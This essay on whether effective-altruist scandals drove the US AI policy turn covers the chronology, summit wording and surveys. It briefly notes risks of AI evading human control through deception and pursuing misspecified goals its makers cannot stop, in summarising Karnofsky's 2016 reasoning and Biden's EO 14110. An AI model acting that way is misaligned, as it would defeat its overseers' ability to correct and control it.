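# Did Effective-Altruist Scandals Cause the AI Policy Turn? Chronology and Counterfactual Tests

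## What is being claimed, and about whom?

Between late 2023 and 2025, the United States, and to a lesser degree other governments, shifted AI policy from safety toward opportunity. One explanation is that the shift was caused by scandals involving effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

Two scandals matter most here. In November 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in a fraud. He was then effective altruism's most famous donor. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days. Journalists paired the two events almost at once. Three days after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) compared the "two Sams" and found a link to effective altruism at both companies.

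The idea that a crypto exchange's bankruptcy affected federal AI policy makes sense only because the effective-altruist movement had already committed many people and much money to AI.

### What effective altruism is

An AFP explainer in The Standard (2026) traces the movement's roots to the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do with their money. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. According to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019), seventeen people at the new Centre for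 Effective Altruism chose the movement's name by a vote on 3 December 2011.

MacAskill defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and trying to improve the world by acting on the answer. As a working assumption, he takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. He deliberately left out any duty to give. The definition also names no cause, so a person can accept it and still think that worrying about AI is a waste of money. Using "effective altruist" to mean "supporter of AI regulation" is therefore much looser than the movement's own usage.

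Effective altruism has no membership roll, so it is hard to say who belongs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of it, yet his sister and co-founder Daniela is married to Karnofsky. OpenAI told a journalist in September 2023 that none of its directors were effective altruists. Two months later, Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) counted three of the six as having "deep ties" to the movement. Of the three, Helen Toner had worked at several EA-linked organisations, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of one of the movement's central institutions. Adam D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with the movement's largest donor, sat on the board of that donor's software company and had voiced similar concerns about AI. How far the board crisis was an effective-altruist scandal depends partly on whether connections like D'Angelo's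 count.

### How part of the movement came to work on AI risk

Global poverty was effective altruism's first large cause. Longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, drew some members toward AI. So did the rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The effective altruist and rationalist communities shared many members and a habit of reasoning in probabilities.

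The decision to put serious money behind the concern came in 2016. On 6 May, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would become a major priority of the Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-making body he led. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives his reasons. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. He mainly worried that people might misuse such a system to gain enormous power, or that it might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers did not expect and could not stop.

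Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident likely overall. He argued from expected value (an outcome's severity multiplied by its probability), under which a small chance of global catastrophe can outweigh a near-certain smaller harm. He added that the field was neglected, with few organisations working on the risks and most of those connected to effective altruism, and that useful technical and policy research was already possible. He also warned that publicity about the risks could lead to distorted media coverage and then to premature or counterproductive regulation. So in 2016 the movement's main funder of AI work was wary of poor regulation as well as of the risks of AI itself.

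Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million the following year (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Opinion among effective altruists shifted more gradually. Global health was clearly the top cause in the movement's 2015 survey, while the priority respondents gave to AI risk has risen steadily since the question first appeared. The *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found that AI risk and animal welfare were the only causes to gain ground after 2022. So the scandals did not push the movement's members away from AI, whatever they did to the movement's reputation elsewhere.

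### Who pays for it

Most of the money comes from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion and that its AI safety grants went back to 2015. Some of this money went directly to policy research. Semafor noted that Open Philanthropy funded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank where Toner was director of strategy.

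Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field, with more than $1 billion on the way for 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose numbers are often best guesses from public information, gives far smaller 2025 totals for other funders: about $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. EA-linked funding for AI safety was therefore growing fast while the federal government was turning away from the subject. This is evidence against the claim that the scandals deprived the movement of AI money, at least after 2024, but it is little evidence of whether officials still wanted to be seen with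 the people who received the grants.

For a short time, Bankman-Fried was another large donor. In October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described millions of dollars going into new political action committees and projects such as his FTX Future Fund, which backed work on long-term risks. The collapse could therefore have hurt the movement's work on AI through both lost money and lost reputation.

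### Two candidate causes and two outcomes

Effective altruism has had at least four setbacks since 2022. The first two were the collapse of FTX and the OpenAI board crisis. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. In January 2025, President Trump signed EO 14179, which replaced the approach of EO 14110, President Biden's AI safety order of October 2023. The Trump administration then renamed the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

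Of the four events, only FTX and the board crisis should be counted as scandals. They happened in and around the movement, and they may have changed what officials did. The veto and the federal reversal are official actions, so they belong to the policy turn that needs explaining. Counting them as scandals would make the turn appear to follow the scandals very closely, because parts of the turn would be counted as both supposed cause and effect.

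The veto came less than four months before EO 14179 and might conceivably have encouraged opponents of regulation in Washington. But to connect the order to the movement's troubles this way, someone would still have to show that those troubles had produced the veto.

### What it means to say that the scandals caused the turn

Suppose a café closes in March, three weeks after a newspaper printed a savage review of it. If the café had been full every night until then and had no other problems, it would still be open without the review, so the review was a *necessary* cause of the closure. Suppose instead that the landlord had already announced a new rent from September that the owner could not pay. The café would have closed anyway, but the review was a *contributing* cause because it drove away the last customers and brought the closure forward by six months. Or suppose that in January, before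 the critic visited, the owner had agreed to sell the premises and hand over the keys in March. In that case the review had no effect on the closure. The sequence of events is the same in all three cases, so it cannot by itself show causation.

The three stories differ in their *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened if one event had been different and as little else as possible had changed. The café's counterfactual is easy to construct, because we can imagine removing the review while leaving the rent, the customers and the landlord the same. FTX is much harder to remove cleanly. If the exchange had been sound, Bankman-Fried would presumably have kept giving to AI projects and to politics, so effective altruism would have had a better reputation but also a richer, more visible lobby. Opponents of AI regulation might have liked that even less. If he had instead never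 met the movement, there would have been neither the scandal nor the money, and that counterfactual could give a different answer.

Whether an influence counts as necessary also depends on how finely we describe the outcome. The review in the second story was necessary for the café to close *in March*, but not for it to close. If we describe the policy turn down to the week and the wording, nearly every influence on it becomes necessary. The useful question is whether the move from safety toward opportunity would have happened in roughly this period.

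### Three readings of the claim

On the *necessary-cause reading*, the turn would not have happened without the scandals. If this is right, the turn should have no real beginnings before them. Officials who later favoured AI opportunity should have been content with safety rules until the news broke, and governments whose officials barely noticed the scandals should not have changed course. The date of EO 14110 is a problem for the FTX version, since Biden signed the order eleven months after the exchange collapsed. A defender could reply that the damage took time, or that it needed the board crisis to complete it. It is hard to name a prominent person who defends this reading outright. It is mostly an impression people form when they see the events listed in order.

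On the more modest *contributing-cause reading*, the scandals made the turn earlier, larger or harsher than it would have been. If so, pressure against AI regulation should be visible before the scandals, then quicken or change its tone in the weeks and months after each one. Semafor came near this view on 21 November 2023, when it described a growing backlash against effective altruism and its arguments about AI. The backlash had "snowballed" within days into "the movement's second major crisis in a year", after FTX. But it was mainly a backlash within the AI industry, more than a year before the federal turn, and the same article described the growing influence of AI safety researchers on government regulators. It also quoted Tallinn, who thought the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. Someone persuaded by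 that could easily conclude that AI companies need *more* outside regulation, so even the direction of the scandal's effect on policy is open to argument.

On the *label reading*, the policy turn had other causes, and the scandals only supplied a way to attack the people who opposed it. If so, policy changes should coincide with other events, such as elections, lobbying campaigns or moves in the competition with China, and attacks on effective altruism should come when there are rules to defeat, however long ago the scandals were. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes something like this. She writes that attacking the movement has become a way for Trump and other opponents of regulation to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI risk before it turns into law. She also lists features that make the movement an easy target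 regardless of any past fraud. In a 2024 survey, 70 per cent of its members leaned left, most were white and male, and their average age was about 32.

The timing fits her account, since the attacks she describes date from September 2026, nearly four years after FTX failed and some twenty months after EO 14179. But they are evidence about a fight in 2026, and applying the same explanation to 2024 or 2025 requires further support that her article does not provide.

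The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* shows how the label works in practice. This partisan 2026 article attacks the people behind an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked the government to slow AI development. It points out that a leader of one group that supported the letter had been a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025, and that Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. FTX's collapse had ended the fund's giving before his time at Longview, so the connection associates the letter with a convicted fraudster but is not evidence about whether the letter was right.

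The label reading is close to the contributing-cause reading. If the FTX fraud made the label more damaging, and this changed even a few votes or one official's mind, then the label was a contributing cause. The label reading is true only if opponents of AI regulation would have won as much, and about as soon, with another slogan.

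## What changed in AI policy, and when?

The necessary-cause, contributing-cause and label readings all make claims about the order of events, which is easy to get wrong. Only about two weeks separate the high point of government interest in AI safety from the OpenAI board crisis. The middle column of the chronology below lists events that someone could plausibly blame for the turn, whether or not they involve effective altruism, and the right-hand column lists official actions.

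| Date | Candidate cause | Policy change |
|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy | |
| 30 Nov 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 30 Oct 2023 | | Biden signs EO 14110 |
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | | Bletchley summit; US announces AISI |
| 2 Nov 2023 | Jury convicts Bankman-Fried of fraud | |
| 17 Nov 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman | |
| May 2024 | | Senate AI roadmap; Seoul summit |
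| July 2024 | Republican platform promises to repeal EO 14110 | |
| Sept 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in California |
| 5 Nov 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election | |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Chinese firm DeepSeek releases its R1 model | Trump revokes EO 14110 |
| 23 Jan 2025 | | Trump signs EO 14179 |
| Late Jan 2025 | DeepSeek's app tops the download charts | |
| 10–11 Feb 2025 | | Paris summit; US and UK decline to sign |
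| June 2025 | | AISI becomes CAISI |
| 1 July 2025 | | Senate strikes out the state-law moratorium |
| 23 July 2025 | | White House publishes AI Action Plan |
| 11 Dec 2025 | | Trump signs order against state AI laws |
| Feb 2026 | | New Delhi summit; US signs |
| Sept 2026 | Trump and others attack effective altruism by name | |

FTX went bankrupt nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly anything that changed in AI politics after the bankruptcy also changed after ChatGPT's release, so a trend that begins in early 2023 is poor evidence that either event caused it. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, coded 14 texts that influential AI figures published between 2017 and 2025, looking for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Expressions of that trust generally increased after ChatGPT's launch, and the writers' positions moved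 further apart. The sample is small, Pérez-Urbina devised the scoring, and the subjects were industry leaders rather than officials, but the findings give some reason to take ChatGPT seriously as a rival cause to the scandal.

### What Biden's order required

In 2023, President Biden issued EO 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. He began with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and set out eight principles. One concerns safety and security. The others cover innovation and competition, workers, equity and civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad.

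The part of Biden's order that was important to people worried about catastrophe depended on the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This was a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing those abilities.

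Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful AI models report to the government. They had to describe their training runs, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and what they had found by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Companies did not need a licence to train or release a model. Other sections of the order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement laboratory, to write testing guidelines, and directed agencies to control their own use of AI.

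Deception and weapons are close to the worries about loss of control and misuse that Karnofsky gave in 2016 for funding AI work, but most of the order's eight principles are not. An opponent of "the Biden AI order" might therefore have been objecting to its labour or civil-rights provisions without thinking about effective altruism.

### What Trump removed, and what he put in its place

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, EO 14110, on 20 January 2025 through EO 14148, according to the US Code notes reproduced by Counsel Stack. People often credit the revocation to EO 14179, as does the OECD (2026) in its policy database, which also dates EO 14179 to 20 January. The AI order was item (ggg) in EO 14148's list of Biden-era actions, which by the usual lettering makes it the fifty-ninth entry. Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's orders on his first day, so the revocation was not a reaction to that week's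 AI news. He may have had a particular reason for including the AI order, and his party had by then been promising its repeal for six months.

The revocation ended the reporting duty and the standing instructions to agencies, but it did not undo what agencies had already done in the nearly fifteen months that the order was in force. Three days later, Trump signed EO 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which required his advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave his advisers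 180 days to write an action plan.

EO 14179 contains one specific complaint about the old approach, besides the general one that it held back innovation. Trump wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This objection applies much better to Biden's principle on equity than to his definition of dangerous models. The complaint stated in an order may not be the real motive, but anyone who thinks Trump was reacting to effective altruism has to explain why he complained about something else.

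The plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 federal actions under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Officials were to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk, speed up permits for data centres, and consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds. But the plan also called for research on making AI systems interpretable and controllable, federal evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks, and tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders, all of which a safety researcher could have proposed.

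AISI's remit narrowed in the same way. The Biden administration had set it up inside NIST in November 2023 to develop tests for advanced models, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, complaining that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. He told it to be industry's main contact in government for testing, to set voluntary standards, and to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies and to assess rival countries' AI systems. It stayed inside NIST, kept its testing role and continued to rely on voluntary agreements. By February 2026, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact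 Summit*, it had an initiative on secure standards for AI agents, meaning systems that act on a user's behalf.

The federal government dropped the word "safety", the duty on companies and the concern with social harms, but kept a smaller programme on weapons and hacking. "From safety to opportunity" is therefore a fair summary of the administration's priorities, but it leaves out the work its officials continued.

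### Counting the words

A second way to date the turn is by the language of the joint statements that governments issued at four AI summits. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries and the European Union. Ten countries and the EU joined the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), also published by the UK government. The Paris statement of February 2025 is on the Prime Minister of Canada's website. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) followed a year later and is published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade.

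The figures below are hand counts from these official texts, excluding titles, lists of signatories and Seoul's annex. "Safety" includes safe and safely, "risk" includes risk-based, "innovation" includes innovative, and "competition" includes competitive, competitors and competitiveness. The counts cover all of EO 14179 but only the first two sections of EO 14110, on purpose and principles, because most of the rest of that order gives agencies detailed directions that have no counterpart in the two-page EO 14179.

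Because the texts differ in length, they are compared by uses of safety terms per 1,000 words. The Paris statement uses safety terms six times in 796 words, or 7.5 times per 1,000. Word counts vary slightly with the method, but the columnist Parmy Olson's count of 799 also gives 7.5.

| Text | Words | Safety | Risk | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO 14110, secs 1–2 (Oct 2023) | 1,587 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
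| Bletchley (Nov 2023) | 1,135 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Seoul (May 2024) | 682 | 17.6 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 0 |
| EO 14179 (Jan 2025) | about 650 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Paris (Feb 2025) | 796 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 0 |
| New Delhi (Feb 2026) | 916 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |

The rate of the word "risk" fell by almost two thirds between Bletchley and Seoul, was close to zero in Paris and reached zero in New Delhi. "Safety" lasted longer, and the Seoul text used it more often per word than the Bletchley text. CEPA's *AI Summitry*, an article from a Washington think tank, independently reports that the New Delhi text contains neither word. "Innovation" peaked at Seoul. The two American orders use it at nearly the same rate, 3.2 and 3.1, while "risk" drops from 9.5 to zero. On this measure, the main change was that officials stopped talking about risk, since most of them had been talking about innovation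 all along.

The counts are small enough that one more "innovation" in EO 14179 would raise its rate by half, so the gap between Paris and New Delhi in that column means little. The fall from 18 uses of "risk" at Bletchley to one in Paris is large enough to avoid this problem.

The counts also don't reflect how each word is used. The only safety term in EO 14179 is in the title of Biden's order. Of the six in the Paris statement, two are in lists of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and two more refer to earlier summits. The competition counts are even more misleading, because most of Biden's six uses concern fair markets and the power of dominant firms, whereas Trump's single use, "economic competitiveness", concerns the national economy. The summit statements contain no competition terms, although *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and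 safety* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, said that attention in Paris had shifted "almost exclusively" to competition. Leaders there competed in speeches and spending announcements, such as President Macron's €109 billion of AI investment, which is not in the joint statement.

Less talk of safety does not always mean less concern about harm. In *Expert Comment*, an Oxford commentary on Paris, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from a safety rhetoric focused on existential threats and toward human rights, sustainability and the future of work. On their account, the Paris signatories shifted their attention from one set of dangers to another. New Delhi is a clearer case of opportunity replacing safety, though its signatories kept a short passage on "secure" and "trustworthy" AI.

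*Leaked*, a report by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduced a Paris draft dated 30 January 2025 whose passages on safety and risk are the same as in the final version. The French hosts had therefore settled the language before Vice-President Vance attacked "excessive regulation" at the summit. They had also dropped a promise governments made in Seoul to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and the summit's French head had recently called catastrophic risks "science fiction".

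The United States then refused to sign the summit statement, which mentions risk once. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told the newsletter Transformer that signing such a draft would not be in the new administration's interests, and Transformer pointed to the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the United Kingdom also refused, partly because it said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance". A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence of how far a government's AI policy had changed.

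None of the four summit statements mentions effective altruism, FTX or OpenAI. Neither does EO 14179, nor do the opening sections of Biden's EO 14110. Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration came before the OpenAI board crisis, so they could not have mentioned it. In the later texts, the omission is weak evidence that the scandals had no effect, because diplomats and presidents seldom name an embarrassment that influenced them. Evidence of a connection would have to come from speeches, private messages or votes.

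### Where the turn stopped

The policy turn was incomplete, because the administration could not stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. According to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), states that passed rules slowing AI's expansion stood to lose federal funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators of both parties broke with the administration nearly five months after the Paris summit and after AISI had been renamed, when the turn was supposedly complete.

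Trump tried again without Congress. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order he signed in December, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and put some federal broadband money at risk for states that kept them. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so Trump also asked for a draft bill that would override state rules. In the opening clause he still criticized Biden's EO 14110, which he had revoked almost eleven months earlier, as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

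States had enacted more than 130 AI-related laws by 2024, up from one in 2016. However, state governments did not generally share the AI safety camp's priorities. Migineishvili and colleagues analysed reports by 18 states' AI committees and found that the committees consistently stressed benefits over risks and tended to discuss risks only cursorily. Senators who voted to protect state laws may have cared about children's safety, local artists or states' rights and had no view on superintelligence.

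Public opinion did not turn either. Surveys in the United States and elsewhere, according to the same paper, consistently find that most people are more concerned than optimistic about AI's effect on daily life. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52 per cent in August 2023. It was still 50 per cent in June 2025, after federal policy had reversed. If the scandals persuaded officials that AI risk was a fringe obsession, they did not persuade the public. A defender of the contributing-cause reading can accept this, since only a few hundred people in Washington had to change their minds. This result is harder to reconcile with the claim that the scandals discredited the idea of AI risk in general.

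### Three possible start dates

The change in international language most plausibly began in spring 2024. The word "risk" was already much rarer in the Seoul text, and "innovation" much more common. In its last paragraph, the leaders looked forward to the "AI Action Summit" in France. Olson and others treat that name as a sign of what happened in Paris, but the next summit's title had already dropped "safety" by 21 May 2024, more than five months before the American election. CEPA likewise describes a gradual shift that began when the Seoul discussions moved beyond frontier laboratories to the use of AI across the economy. The bipartisan Senate roadmap also appeared in May 2024.

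This date is problematic because the Seoul summit was also a high point for safety. Leaders backed new and larger AI safety institutes, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, counts major developers' voluntary commitments to adopt safety frameworks as the summit's most significant result. In Washington, EO 14110 stayed in force for another eight months. The agenda began to broaden in spring 2024, and this could have led to a turn or gone no further.

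Anyone who thinks governments changed AI policy because power changed hands would naturally date the turn to the US election of November 2024. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentator for the defence think tank RUSI wrote that the Paris summit was about "adapting to post-election political realities" and admitted to having underestimated how fast priorities were changing. The election explains the speed of change in early 2025 well, but it cannot explain the changes at the Seoul summit, which took place in May 2024.

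Federal policy legally changed in January 2025. This is the easiest date to defend because the order ceased to be in force on the 20th.

FTX and the board crisis came before all three dates, so choosing among them can't rule out the scandals as a cause. The choice does affect which other causes are possible and whom a scandal must have influenced. If the turn began in spring 2024, the election, the SB 1047 veto and DeepSeek all came too late to start it. The board crisis, only six months earlier, then looks like a strong candidate, but it would have to have influenced the French government's choice of a name and the wording of a text that eleven parties negotiated. If the turn began with the election, the board crisis was a year old and FTX two, and either would have to have affected who won or what the winner meant to do about AI. If it began in January 2025, the election becomes a candidate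 cause, and by far the closest in time.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model is a poor explanation for the AI policy turn, whichever date the turn is given. Olson thought that fear of China probably explained the American refusal to sign in Paris, and the timing fits. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked EO 14110, and its app reached the top of the charts only after he had signed EO 14179. Rivalry with China may well have driven both orders, but the DeepSeek shock came too late to cause either.

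For the federal turn, July 2024, when the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, is arguably a more informative date than any of the three. After that, the election decided whether the repeal would happen and the inauguration decided when. Any cause of the promise must have come before it, so the possible causes are ChatGPT, the lobbying and alarm that followed it, Biden's order itself, the FTX fraud and the OpenAI boardroom fight, which was then less than eight months old.

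## Did the FTX collapse change AI policy?

The FTX collapse came early enough to have influenced the policy turn, and could have done so in three ways. Officials might have come to distrust effective altruists and whatever they recommended. Groups working on AI safety, and politicians sympathetic to them, might have lost money they needed. Or the government's crackdown on cryptocurrency after the fraud might have pushed wealthy investors toward Trump, who then gave them the AI policy they wanted. This third explanation does not depend on effective altruism's reputation or on Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement.

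### The collapse

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that held its customers' deposits. Bankman-Fried also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research, and let it spend those deposits. In early November 2022, CoinDesk reported that Alameda's assets consisted largely of a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

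Bankman-Fried had close ties to effective altruism. When he was a student, MacAskill encouraged him to "earn to give", or take a highly paid job in order to donate the income. Ten years later, MacAskill and four others wrote a progress report for Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.

Sam Bankman-Fried's connections to AI and politics were looser. His companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic, expecting a return. Prosecutors alleged that he had used more than $100 million of customers' money for campaign contributions to both parties before the 2022 midterm elections, to influence cryptocurrency regulation. Protect Our Future, a political action committee he funded, spent over $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former AI governance researcher at Oxford, in a Democratic primary in Oregon. But the committee campaigned on preventing pandemics, and Flynn lost in May 2022.

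### Did officials think worse of effective altruists?

For the scandal to change AI policy by damaging effective altruism's reputation, an official would have to know what effective altruism is, connect it with the fraud, and think less of AI safety proposals as a result. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of several groups by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement.

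| Dates | Who answered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | US adults | 6,130 |
| December 2022 | Members of the EA community | 1,312 on the FTX questions |
| Nov 2022 – Feb 2023 | University students who had come across EA | 233 |
| July – Sept 2024 | US adults | 4,890 |
| Feb – April 2025 | US adults | about 5,600 |

The damage was clearest inside the movement. In December 2022, members' average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the collapse. Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, satisfaction fell for 43 per cent, stayed the same for 53 per cent and rose for 4 per cent. Most of the falls were of one point, but 31 per cent of respondents had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. By March 2024, Rethink Priorities had found in a follow-up that trust in the central organisations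 was slightly lower still, and that 46 per cent wanted the community to change more than it had.

People changed their behaviour as well. The movement's newsletter had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse, and lost about 150 a month in the ten months after it. New pledges to Giving What We Can fell by around 70 per cent in 2023. A shortage of money for outreach may explain some of this.

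The members who mattered most to AI policy were the least shaken. Survey respondents who ranked long-term risks, including AI, more highly reported less concern and wanted less change in the community. Only a quarter of all respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles, but 38 per cent said they were less likely to associate themselves with it publicly. That reluctance could later have made it easier for opponents to present their old affiliations as a secret.

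Few outsiders associated effective altruism with FTX. Of the 233 students who had come across the movement, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what it was and where they had heard of it. (An early version of the result gave 18 because it included five people who had not encountered the movement.) A student could think less of effective altruism because of FTX without mentioning it in response to these questions. Still, a Rethink Priorities survey of adults in early 2025 estimated that only 1 to 2 per cent had any real knowledge of the movement. Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of it, but 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. More people knew of FTX (16 per cent) and Bankman-Fried (20 per cent), though both figures had fallen slightly since the previous summer.

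In the 2025 survey, people who clearly understood what effective altruism was gave it an average rating of 4.4 if they had heard of FTX and 5.6 if they hadn't. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss 2024) found that all nine respondents who alluded to FTX when describing the movement viewed it negatively, and they made up more than half of everyone with a negative view. These groups are tiny, and some of these people may have heard of effective altruism only because of the fraud, in which case FTX didn't lower an opinion they already had. But congressional staff and White House advisers read the news closely and are much more likely than the average adult to have heard of both effective altruism and FTX. A survey of the general public could therefore miss a real effect on the few hundred people who make AI policy.

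None of the surveys covered people working in policy. When a reader of *Pulse 2024* suggested surveying them, Moss replied that this would need a separate study, which Rethink Priorities would gladly run if someone paid for it. By mid-2023, effective-altruist organisers had heard that people working in policy were unusually frightened by FTX. They found this plausible, though one suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimated how much anyone else cared. This rumour is weak evidence because it is second-hand, but unlike the surveys it concerns people in policy.

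Staffing in Washington offices in 2023 points the other way. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows, AI specialists placed in government offices. By autumn 2023, current and former fellows were working at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees important to AI legislation. The offices that took them on either didn't know who had funded the programme or didn't object.

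The FTX collapse is also not needed to explain why Republicans, whose party carried out the policy turn, viewed effective altruism less favourably than Democrats did. In 2025 the researchers gave people who had never heard of effective altruism a short, neutral description of it, which mentioned AI as one of its causes. Half of Republicans and 67 per cent of Democrats responded positively. Both figures were lower than in 2024, and the fall was larger among Republicans. These respondents were very unlikely to be reacting to FTX, since they had only just learned about the movement.

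### How much money disappeared?

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022. By the end of June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million, about 15 per cent of the money. Biological risks and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million, and effective altruism $34 million.

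Most of the AI grants in the update paid for research and training. The largest was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. Another $1.5 million went to a Cornell mathematician, his students and his collaborators for work on alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The clearest policy grant was $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists to pay two people to work on skilled immigration and AI policy for three years. If the fund's other AI grants were similar, the AI safety movement lost far more researchers than lobbyists when the fund collapsed.

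Even so, the fund was large for its field. Twenty million dollars in about four months is a rate of $60 million a year. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, gave $63.6 million to AI safety in 2024. Open Philanthropy's own figure for that year, $168 million, covers a wider range of work. On the lower estimate, a surviving Future Fund might have nearly matched Open Philanthropy. That probably overstates its giving, since some of its early total came from an open call for applications that it had no immediate plans to repeat.

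Not all the promised money arrived. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* warns that its totals for the fund may be too high if many grants went unpaid. Fortune (2022) reported that ProPublica, a news organisation, had received only the first instalment of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried family foundation, and that the remaining payments were on hold.

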